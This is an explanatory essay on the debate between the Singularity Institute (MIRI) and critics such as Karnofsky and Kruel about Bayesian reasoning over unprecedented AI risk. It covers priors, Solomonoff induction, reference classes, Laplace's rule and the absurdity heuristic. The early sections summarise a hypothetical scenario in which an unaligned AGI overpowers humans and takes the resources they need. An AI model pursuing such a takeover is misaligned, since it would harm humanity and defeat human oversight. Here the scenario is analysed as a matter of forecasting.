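# Bayesian reasoning at the Singularity Institute and the case for discounting outlandish claims

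## The Singularity Institute's claim and the probability theory behind it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, is a research charity in Berkeley, California. Its best-known claim is that people may one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines would wipe out humanity unless their makers took great care to prevent it. The Institute had no past cases of this to point to. Its writers defended the claim with Bayesian probability, a mathematical account of how strongly a person should believe something given the evidence.

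Critics replied that people should discount such claims. The best known critic was Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; another was the blogger Alexander Kruel. The two sides argued mostly on blogs between 2007 and 2013, and much of their disagreement was about how to reason about unprecedented dangers, whether or not they came from AI.

### The Institute and its claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded the Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such an AI humane values would be a serious problem in its own right, and the Institute moved most of its research to that problem. From 2006 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI.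 These led to the community blog LessWrong, where much of the later argument took place.

Michael Vassar, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also regularly spoke for the Institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Vassar as president from 2009 to 2012 and Muehlhauser as executive director from 2011 to 2015. Salamon co-wrote two of the Institute's main statements of its case, one of them with Muehlhauser in 2012.

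The earlier of the two is a short paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that a very capable AI, indifferent to humans, might have other uses for the scarce energy and matter that humans need to survive. They dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion. They also thought the change could come suddenly, because an AI that can do AI research can improve itself, and the improved version can find further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good named this process the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that the easiest improvements would come first and that returns might then diminish. They still expected a fast pace overall, partly because plenty of cheap hardware might already be available by the time anyone wrote the right software. They wrote that nobody knew how to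 build a human-level AI, so nobody could be confident of seeing one within a few decades, or rule it out.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky summarized his understanding of the Institute's 2012 position in six steps. This summary frames most of the later debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at human level or above, but Karnofsky used the term for something much stronger.

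1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an AGI, a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function (a rule that scores possible outcomes) and will try to get the highest score it can.
3. Its intelligence will give it the power to reshape the world to that end, and humans will be unable to stop it.
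4. It is therefore crucial that the utility function fit reasonably well with what humans want. An AGI with such a "Friendly" function would change the world for the better, while an "Unfriendly" one would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. The function will be Unfriendly unless someone takes great care over it, because the things that humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
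6. It is therefore crucial to develop a theory of Friendliness, so that the first powerful AGI is a Friendly one.

This is a critic's wording, but it agrees closely with what the Institute had published. Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions about what matters, and the other four are predictions. Karnofsky found the whole scenario less likely than it first looks because each prediction could turn out false.

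The Institute now makes a stronger claim. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI, if it arrives this decade, will bring an unprecedented catastrophe, and the organisation wants all work towards such AI to stop. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Between 2007 and 2013 the argument concerned a weaker claim, the "some chance" of Karnofsky's first step, which raises the questions of how large that chance is and how anyone would know.

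### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, is a rule for changing a probability when new evidence comes in. The Institute's writers treated it as the standard for good reasoning in general, and Yudkowsky taught it to beginners in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*. The theorem has three parts. The prior is the probability of a claim before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the claim's probability after considering the evidence.

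The theorem is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 999 mean one chance that the claim is true for every 999 that it is false, which is a probability of one in a thousand. In this form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it, the calculation is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 999. Evidence that is 100 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false raises the posterior odds to 100 to 999. The probability of the claim is then 100 / (100 + 999), or about 9%.

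Counting cases shows why the figure is much lower than many people expect from evidence with a ratio of 100. Suppose that one of 1,000 claims is true, and that the evidence always appears for a true claim and appears for 1% of false ones. It will appear for the one true claim and for about ten of the 999 false ones, so about one in eleven claims with this evidence is true. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the odds to 10,000 to 999, or a probability of about 91%.

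Two people can look at the same evidence, do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree, because they started from different priors or judge the likelihood ratio differently. The dispute over the Institute involves both kinds of disagreement.

Yudkowsky often measured evidence in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, two bits a ratio of 4, and a ratio of 100 is about 6.6 bits. When independent pieces of evidence are combined, their ratios multiply and their bits add. It takes about ten bits to bring a claim with prior odds of 1 to 999 up to even odds. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky (2007) applied this to a lottery with some 131 million possible tickets. With 28 bits of evidence for one ticket, the odds that it is the winner are about 2 to 1, and with 34 bits the chance of being wrong falls below 1%. On this view, an improbable claim needs a definite amount of evidence,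 and ordinary life sometimes supplies very large amounts.

To make decisions using probabilities, the Institute and many of its critics used expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, a player has a 30% chance of winning 40 cents, a 20% chance of winning 50 cents and a 50% chance of winning 10 cents. The expected value of a round is 12 + 10 + 5 = 27 cents, and the player can expect to average about that much over many rounds.

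The same calculation gives more troubling results when the stakes are very large. A one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths has the same expected death toll as one certain death, and if the outcome is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any effort. Some supporters of the Institute told Karnofsky that it was a good investment even if its probability of success was tiny. He rejected this argument and pointed out that Vassar and Yudkowsky did too. They held that donors should support the Institute only if they found it a strong organisation with strong arguments. Their case for supporting it therefore depended on the probability of success being more than tiny.

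### Probability for an event without precedent

In medicine, a prior can come from counting patients. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) uses the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects about one person in 15,000. One eye abnormality occurs in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 10. A person with the abnormality therefore has roughly a one in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome. Every number here is a frequency that somebody could check by examining more patients.

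Nobody can count past cases to estimate the probability that a smarter-than-human AI would destroy humanity, because nobody has built one. If "probability" meant only observed frequency, the claim would have no probability, and it would be meaningless for a believer to call it likely or for a critic to call it very unlikely. Either statement makes sense only if a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is, or ought to be, given what that person knows.

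This raises the worry that the numbers merely describe feelings. Yudkowsky answered that they should be calibrated. People who call something 98% certain, he wrote, usually mean that they feel almost sure, but they should use the figure only if they think they could answer a hundred independent questions of equal difficulty and get about two wrong. Too much caution is also an error, so someone who says "98%" a thousand times and is wrong only five times should have said 99.5%.

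Calibration compares a person's stated probabilities with what happened, over many statements. The Institute's central claim, however, will come true once or not at all. If someone gives it a 10% chance and it turns out false, that result is very little evidence against the 10% estimate. A sceptic who wants to check the forecaster has to use their answers to other questions, and decide which of those questions were similar enough to count.

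In the comments on GiveWell's June 2010 blog post *Singularity Summit*, Karnofsky said that he could tell the probability of some claims was very low, but lacked the mental precision to say how low. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that a person can often set a minimum probability without naming an exact figure. He could not say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he put the chance at one in a thousand or more, so he should be as willing to bet on it as on an event with known odds of one in a thousand. This method works for copper because most people have some feel for markets. Karnofsky's complaint was that he had no such feel for the Institute's chances of success, and comparing bets does not provide one.

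### Two objections under one name

An outlandish claim here means one that clashes with ordinary expectations of what the world is like, whatever its actual probability. People who want to discount such claims may have either of two easily confused objections in mind.

One view is that strangeness makes a claim less probable. This is a disagreement about which numbers to use in Bayes' theorem. Someone who holds this view might say that the prior odds in the earlier example should have been 1 to 999,999. The same evidence then gives a posterior probability of about one in 10,000 instead of 9%. More evidence could still persuade that person, and the theorem can be used to calculate how much they would need.

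The other objection, which does not dispute the 9%, is that people should not act on extraordinary conclusions even when the reasoning behind them seems sound. In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, Kruel (2011) said explicitly that he was worried about the scale of the consequences if such conclusions were wrong, not about their weirdness. He proposed drawing a line beyond which people would decline to follow even their best methods. In a comment below the essay, someone who appears to be Kruel accepts that badly designed AI has at least a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, but still objects to using the vast stakes this implies to calculate what to do. That position is incompatible with believing the claim improbable because it is strange.

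Kruel was resisting a habit admired on LessWrong, the drive to follow one's beliefs through to their implications. *Taking Ideas Seriously*, an essay on the forum, holds up Vassar and Yudkowsky as models of it. A reader who shares that ideal will find Kruel's position baffling, because if the probability and the stakes are right, there seems to be nothing left to object to. Kruel could answer that the methods might be faulty in ways nobody has noticed. But then it is fair to ask why the 9%, or the 20%, did not already include that possibility.

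### The exchange from 2007 to 2013

Yudkowsky's essay on amounts of evidence appeared on 24 September 2007. The following month he published the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger's baseless threat of enormous harm dominates an expected-value calculation. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a solution.

GiveWell entered the debate on 29 June 2010, when Karnofsky, who had spoken with Vassar and read some of LessWrong, wrote that AI deserved serious discussion but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. His exchange with Beckstead followed in August. In 2011 he interviewed representatives of the Institute and published a transcript of a long conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. That year the physicist Michael Nielsen, who belonged to neither camp, tried to work out what range of probabilities a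 sensible person could hold in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* Kruel's essay, also from 2011, grew out of an exchange between Karnofsky and Louie Helm of the Institute.

Karnofsky published his full critique on LessWrong in May 2012. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, told him that the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the Institute had never clearly addressed in writing. By September, both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had posted replies. That December the Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it announced its new name, which it said was meant to avoid confusion between the two organisations (MIRI 2013). Yudkowsky returned to Pascal's mugging in May 2013 with a long reply to Hanson's suggestion.

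## Setting a starting probability for a claim with no precedent

Bayes' theorem turns a prior into a posterior, but the prior has to come from somewhere else. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes an establishment view among Bayesians that rational people must keep their probabilities consistent and update them correctly, but may start from any prior they like. That freedom matters a great deal when there are no past cases to count. Suppose one person starts by giving the Institute's claim one chance in ten and another gives it one in a billion. If they agree on how much each piece of evidence should shift the odds, their odds will still differ by a factor of about 100 million after they have seen all of it.

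Writers on both sides looked for a principled way to choose the prior. They tried measuring the complexity of the hypothesis, counting similar past cases, and working from how long people had tried and failed to build AI.

### Counting the bits in a hypothesis

Yudkowsky favoured a complexity penalty. A hypothesis that takes K bits to specify gets a prior of about 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves it. Twenty bits cost a factor of 1,048,576, and it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of that size to bring the hypothesis back to about even odds. As with the lottery ticket, evidence that strong is not rare. In *Pascal's Muggle*, his 2013 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky noted that watching 20 coin flips and writing down the results supplies it. (For claims about affecting enormous numbers of people he thought a leverage penalty was needed as well, which lowers the prior in proportion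 to the number affected.)

The length of the computer program needed to simulate an explanation is a better measure of its complexity than the number of words in it. Yudkowsky's example in *Occam's Razor* is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it," which is short only because the listener already knows what a witch is. Similarly, Norse tribespeople could easily blame lightning on an angry Thor because human brains contain the machinery for understanding anger, whereas Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, take years of mathematics to explain. But a fairly short program could simulate Maxwell's equations, while simulating Thor would take a program for an entire intelligent, emotional mind. Thor is therefore a much more complex explanation and starts with a much lower prior.

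Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, makes this idea precise. It treats all observations as one long string of zeros and ones, and every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the string. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of (1/2)^n. The method then multiplies that weight by the probability the program assigned to the data observed so far. It predicts the next bit by taking the average of all the programs' predictions, using these weights.

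Yudkowsky used coin flips to show how the method balances simplicity against fit. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, a program for a fair coin assigns that sequence a probability of 1/64. A program for a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence assigns it a probability of 1, which is 64 times better, but the program has to store the six results. Those six extra bits lower its starting probability by a factor of 64, which cancels the advantage. Witchcraft is an even worse explanation of the sequence 0101010101, because someone who blames a witch must still describe the whole sequence, and the accusation makes the description longer.

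The Thor example is weaker than it seems, because a program that describes the whole world already has to describe human minds and could reuse that code for Thor. Most of the extra length would come from his supernatural powers. One reader, commenting on *Occam's Razor*, argued that the Norse would have done badly in life if they had judged hypotheses by the length of computer programs, because their own language contained useful information about their world.

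The same consideration applies to the Institute's claim, which needs no new physics and concerns a world that already contains brains, computers and programmers. In Solomonoff induction, the probability of a future event is the combined weight of all the programs that match the past and then produce the event, so the length of the sentence predicting the event is no guide to its probability. The complexity penalty is a good reason to doubt a stranger who claims magic powers, but nobody has used it to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

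Nobody could do so exactly, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. If a computer program could eventually learn to predict every pattern a computer can generate, someone could write a second program that runs the first at each step and outputs whichever bit the first gave a probability of no more than 50%. The second program's output would be a pattern that a computer can generate, but the first program would never learn to predict it. A predictor that learns all such patterns therefore cannot be a computer program.

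The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a long run of zeros. In an ordinary language such as Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But someone could design a language in which the second program is shorter, and a Solomonoff predictor using that language might expect the next digit to be a one.

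The usual reply is that a program written for one language can run in any other through an interpreter of fixed length. The choice of language therefore changes program lengths by at most the length of the interpreter, and with enough data the predictions converge. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that the choice can produce arbitrary predictions when there is little data, and recommends feeding the predictor existing scientific knowledge first. This is sensible, but the interpreter can be long enough to matter. A 100-bit interpreter would allow two people's priors for the same hypothesis to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

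Neth sees a further problem in combining this reply with the usual answer to uncomputability, which is to use an approximation that a computer can run. Such approximations do not always converge with one another, so people who use them and start with different languages may keep disagreeing however much data they collect.

### Counting similar cases

In 1993, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting. Someone taking the inside view thinks about the details of the case at hand, such as the plan and its obstacles. Someone taking the outside view looks at how a reference class of similar past cases turned out. The outside view often works better for everyday plans. In one study that Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished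 one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too.

Hanson wanted to forecast technology in the same way. His June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity* used past jumps in the growth rate as the reference class. *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, gives his figures in more detail. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each switch made growth 60 to 250 times faster.

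Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. If each era lasts a similar number of doublings, the next jump is overdue. Animal brains went through 16 doublings before humans appeared, and that comparison suggests a jump by around 2075. Hanson thought the most likely cause of the jump was machines that could replace human labour, and he expected the economy to double every week to month afterwards.

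This reference class gives a high prior for an enormous change within a century. It gives much less support to the Institute's fear that one machine might take over the world. Hanson argued that with each new era, the group that started it gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, for example, but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. The class is also very small. Only the switches to farming and industry are reasonably well documented, and Hanson called the earlier ones very speculative.

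The LessWrong user taw got a very different answer in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. He put belief in a coming technological "singularity" in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. A long run of failures supports a low prior, but not a prior of zero. The class is also a flawed guide to the Institute's claim, because no one would be left to record a correct prophecy of human extinction. In the comments, Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he also gave a success rate of zero. He called this sort of exchange "Reference Class Tennis".

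Ambitious technical projects are another possible class, and one more favorable to the Institute's first prediction. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) lists 11 major goals that scientific fields set themselves and achieved, with a median time of 75 years. AI research is usually said to have started in 1956, so it would reach its goal in 2031 if it took that long. The list leaves out fields that failed, but Davidson tried to allow for this.

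Yudkowsky had objected to this way of choosing priors before any of these proposals were made. In a 2005 mailing list discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will happen instead of looking at how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky (2005), who signed his reply as a research fellow of the Institute, answered that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past cases were similar enough. Hanson suggested collecting predictions of events that forecasters had called unprecedented and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why he should not use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He argued that someone who invents a class after forming an opinion already has a good idea of what the result will be.

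Yudkowsky's later essay compares the students' essays to balls drawn from one barrel, where earlier draws help a lot in predicting the next. He thought the invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI had too little in common for the first to help predict the second, and preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that people should ask how reliable their concepts have been. Yudkowsky relied on the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving", so it is fair to ask him how well other people have done with them. He gave good reasons to distrust convenient reference classes, but his alternative has no better record for events of this kind.

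Asking experts does not solve the problem either. Researchers at the Institute collected 257 predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s, 95 of which included an estimate of when it would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI*, which analyses them, found that the experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts.

### Counting the years of failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for something that has never happened, such as the creation of an AGI. By 2000, researchers had been trying to build one for 44 years without success. The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first year all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

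The calculation is easiest to follow with points on a line. Drop one point at random on a line from 0 to 1 to set the value of p, then drop another point for each year of research. A year succeeds if its point lands below p. All 44 years fail only if p is the lowest of the 45 points, and since each point is equally likely to be the lowest, the chance of that is 1/45. By the same reasoning, the chance of 54 failures in a row is 1/55. Given that the first 44 years have failed, the chance that the next ten fail too is 1/55 divided by 1/45, or 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of success by 2010. For the next 50 years the chance of continued failure is 45/95, or 47%, which leaves 53% for success by 2050. In general, after n failures:

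chance of success in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

Under this rule, a person who in 2000 knew nothing about AI except its record of failure would have given it a better than even chance of success within 50 years. Davidson, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, did the same calculation with the 64 years to 2020. He got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but argued that this was too high.

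His main objection is that the rule's starting assumption is far too optimistic. It treats all values of p as equally likely, which makes the chance of success 50% in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely go that well, and people could have known this before AI research began. That optimism is why the rule's estimate is still too high after 64 failures. The first-decade figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month.

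Davidson kept the general method but let the user choose four inputs. One is the chance of success on the first trial. Another, which he calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The remaining two are the date when the trials began and the definition of a trial. With one virtual success, as in Laplace's rule, and a first-trial chance of 1/N, the formula becomes:

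chance of success in the next m trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table applies the formula to the position in 2000, after 44 failed years.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next 10 years | Chance in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 18% | 53% |
| 1/100 | 7% | 26% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 13% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 5% |

Davidson favoured a first-year chance of AGI between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He based these numbers on reference classes. For the ambitious goals of scientific fields, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he thought the figure for AGI should be below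 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Decades of failure are only weak evidence against success in the next year if the chance of success in the first year was already low. Forty-four years of failure reduce Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/46, but they reduce a starting estimate of 1/300 only to 1/344. A sceptic in 2000 who gave AGI a tiny chance because attempts to build it had failed for so long would have been relying on an earlier belief that it was extremely hard to build.

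Laplace's rule gives 18% for the decade after 2000 whether a trial is a month or a year, but counting effort instead of time makes a large difference. The number of researchers and the computing power they use have grown quickly, so a coming decade may contain far more trials than a past one. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' years of work and 15% when he counted computing power. He combined these, allowed for a later start date and for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He meant this as a prior, to be updated on evidence he had deliberately left out, such as how capable AI systems already were and how fast they were improving.

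A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" for AGI was. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are a way to produce a reasonable spread of probabilities over how much time or effort AGI will take, and need not be real. He says the inputs affect the result much more than the idea of repeated trials does.

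Another reader, commenting on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading and to greatly extended lifespans. Davidson had used a similar check, reasoning that if scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and the method predicts that several will arrive within ten years, the first-year chance is probably too high. Even a good prior of this sort estimates only the chance that AGI will arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

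### Whether an unattainable ideal can guide people

Each of these methods takes a good deal of judgement to produce a number. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks Bayesians underestimate how much reasoning depends on such judgement. In *Against strong bayesianism* he accepts Bayesian statistics as a useful set of tools, but argues against the view that people reason well to the extent that they approximate an ideal Bayesian reasoner. He cites Yudkowsky as holding this view.

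Ngo argues that ideal reasoning differs in kind from human reasoning. He compares the ideal reasoner to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. Even if the table contained the best action for every situation that might arise over a million years, studying it would not teach anyone how to think, because the machine does no thinking. Likewise, a Solomonoff predictor simulates every possible universe, so it never has to decide, as people do, which few hypotheses are worth considering.

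Ngo also imagines a conversation in which Alice tries to follow the ideal literally. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so she asks whether she should worry about evil demons. Bob, the Bayesian, says that would waste her time. An ideal Bayesian gains nothing from making predictions in advance, so she asks whether she can stop testing her ideas that way. Bob says no, because unlike the ideal reasoner, she is biased. Bob keeps using common sense to decide which parts of the ideal to copy. Ngo concludes that habits such as starting from base rates and updating often are good, but that each should be defended on its own merits. He thinks appealing to proofs about an ideal reasoner makes people's conclusions look more objective than they are.

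Defenders reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, a tutorial written for LessWrong, presents the method as an exact recipe for finding truth, which people can try to approximate. One commenter on Ngo's essay compared it to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine of maximum efficiency. An engineer who understands the equations knows what to aim for, even though the equations alone will not improve a car's engine. Another commenter described working on a company's spelling and grammar checker. He realised that its code was a muddled version of Bayes' theorem and noticed two numbers that had no good reason to differ. This led him to discover that his colleagues had been testing the program partly on its training data, and fixing this improved the program.

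In the grammar checker example, the ideal helped someone who could also test the corrected program and see that it worked better. A person choosing a prior for human extinction has no such test. The ideal can still help somewhat, for instance by showing that a story is not probable just because it is easy to tell. But it cannot show whether the prior should be one in ten or one in a billion. Ngo's warning about false objectivity applies most strongly to anyone who presents such a number as the result of Bayesian reasoning alone.

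## Whether sounding outlandish is evidence against a claim

People often reject a forecast about technology by saying "That's absurd!", without choosing a prior or weighing any evidence. Yudkowsky thought they objected to such forecasts more violently than to other odd claims, and he examined the habit in a 2007 essay, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. He gave the name "absurdity heuristic" to judging a claim improbable because it seems absurd on its surface, such as a story about an egg unscrambling itself or about a thinking machine.

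The heuristic of doubting outlandish claims is often right. Most objects do not fall upwards, so anyone who doubts a report of one that did will usually be correct. Helium balloons are an exception, and Yudkowsky wanted to know when people could predict such exceptions.

### Where the absurdity heuristic fails

He described three situations. In one, people know the underlying laws, so someone who can calculate how fast a balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd the result seems. His historical example was the inventor Lee de Forest, who faced a fraud charge in 1913 for selling stock in the Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said it would be possible to transmit the human voice across the Atlantic before many years, and his accusers called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". A commercial radio telephone service between New York and London opened in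 1927.

People also go wrong when they let a surface rule outweigh other abstract information, such as statistics. Yudkowsky believed studies had found that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, and that people could not accept this because it clashes with the rule that medicine cures. In the remaining situation, the surface rules themselves change, so what looks normal at the start of a period is a bad guide to what will look normal at the end. Yudkowsky thought this was true of the future over intervals of about fifty years.

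The Institute had to rely mainly on this last point, that absurdity is a poor guide over such a long period. It could not answer "That's absurd!" with a law that settled the matter, because nobody could calculate what a smarter-than-human AI would do the way a physicist can calculate the rise of a balloon.

Yudkowsky still treated known physical laws as a limit on what might happen. Many events of the 20th century would have seemed absurd in the 19th, he wrote, but as far as anyone knows, none of them broke the law of conservation of energy, already known in 1850. A reader replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. The correction is fair, but Yudkowsky's distinction still holds. A forecast that conflicts with a well-tested physical law is much less credible than one that conflicts with people's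 sense of what is normal.

He ended with the stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" had predicted the future worse than if they had said "I don't know" and spread probability evenly over the possibilities ("maximum entropy").

### Scoring "Absurd!" against "I don't know"

One reader doubted this because the absurd-sounding things people remember are the ones that happened, which are a heavily selected sample. A fair test of the heuristic would have to include all the predictions made in 1900, even the silly ones that came to nothing. The same reader recalled seeing a list of predictions from that year and thinking that perhaps half were right or close to it. One person's memory of one list is weak evidence, but the objection to the sample is sound.

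Another reader suggested thinking of "Absurd!" as a bet. A logarithmic score makes the idea exact. The forecaster gives each claim a probability and, once the outcome is known, pays a penalty that depends on the probability given to what actually happened:

penalty in bits = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who gives a claim a 50% probability is penalized one bit whether the claim is true or false. A forecaster who gives it 1% is penalized 0.01 bits if it is false and 6.6 bits if it is true. The table shows the average penalty per claim for three forecasters, each of whom gives every absurd-sounding claim one fixed probability.

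| Share of absurd claims that come true | Always says 1% | Always says 10% | Always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 1.01 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

As the reader argued, if 10% of absurd claims come true, someone who gives each one a 1% chance does worse than someone who gives it 10%. But both do much better than someone who says "I don't know" and gives it 50%. The 1% forecaster does worse than the 50% forecaster only when about 15% or more of the claims come true.

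The threshold is lower for people who use "absurd" to mean a lower probability. Someone who takes it to mean one in a million scores worse than the 50% forecaster once about 5% of the claims come true. If they take it to mean impossible, they receive an infinite penalty the first time a claim comes true.

Yudkowsky's claim may be true of people who treat absurd things as impossible, but it is probably false of people who only consider them less likely. The reader who had complained about the sample later made much the same distinction. "Absurd" can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility, or that the speaker gives it a probability below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He thought a lack of surface plausibility was some evidence against a claim, but could never by itself justify such a low probability for a forecast about the distant future.

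The comparison with 50% is also rather generous to "Absurd!". "I don't know" means 50% only for a plain yes-or-no question. A detailed forecast is one of many possible futures, and a person who spread probability evenly over them would give it much less than 50%.

### How far strangeness should move a probability

If strangeness is some evidence, its likelihood ratio shows how much it is worth.

Nobody has measured how often true and false forecasts about the next fifty years sound outlandish, but invented figures can illustrate the effect. If 60% of true forecasts and 90% of false ones sound outlandish when first made, the likelihood ratio is 60/90, or two-thirds. A forecast with a prior of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by two-thirds gives 2 to 27, or about 7%. Sounding outlandish therefore counts against the forecast, but not by much. On the same figures, 40% of true forecasts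 and 10% of false ones sound ordinary, so sounding ordinary would raise the forecast's probability from 10% to about 31%.

Now suppose a stranger claims to have magic powers, and that one in 100,000 of the true things strangers say sounds like magic, compared with one in 100 of the false things. The likelihood ratio is one to a thousand, which lowers a prior of 10% to about 0.01%. Strangeness is strong evidence against the claim here because the world of daily conversation is stable, so true statements about it almost never sound like magic.

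A sceptic could reply that far fewer than 60% of true forecasts sound outlandish. If only 10% did, the 10% prior would fall to about 1%. That is much lower, but still far above the probabilities that some people give to the Institute's claim. For strangeness alone to reduce 10% to one in a million, true forecasts would have to sound outlandish about 110,000 times less often than false ones. That is hard to believe, given how much changed during the 20th century.

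Discounting a claim because it sounds outlandish can also count the same evidence twice. A person may already have given the claim a low prior because nothing like a smarter-than-human AI has ever existed. If the claim sounds strange to that person for the same reason, its strangeness is not new evidence and should not lower the probability again.

### Disasters that nobody has seen

Possible disasters are especially hard to assess because people judge them by the ones they have lived through. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, explained this with research on floods. People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. One researcher concluded that they treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what could happen. Dams can make this worse by stopping the small floods, so that people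 feel safe and build on the plain. The rare large flood then does so much damage that the average yearly loss goes up.

Yudkowsky inferred that people would tend to underestimate the probability of human extinction, whatever its true value, because nobody has ever experienced it. He also suspected, though he called this only his own observation, that the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of myths and films and then stop expecting a forecast to involve any expertise.

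Experts have dismissed real dangers as absurd. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could be used to build nuclear weapons, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. Lord Kelvin, by contrast, used several independent calculations from well-established theories to argue that the Earth must be less than forty million years old, and he was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. His error is a problem for the rule that calculation should override a surface impression, because a calculation helps only if it leaves out nothing important.

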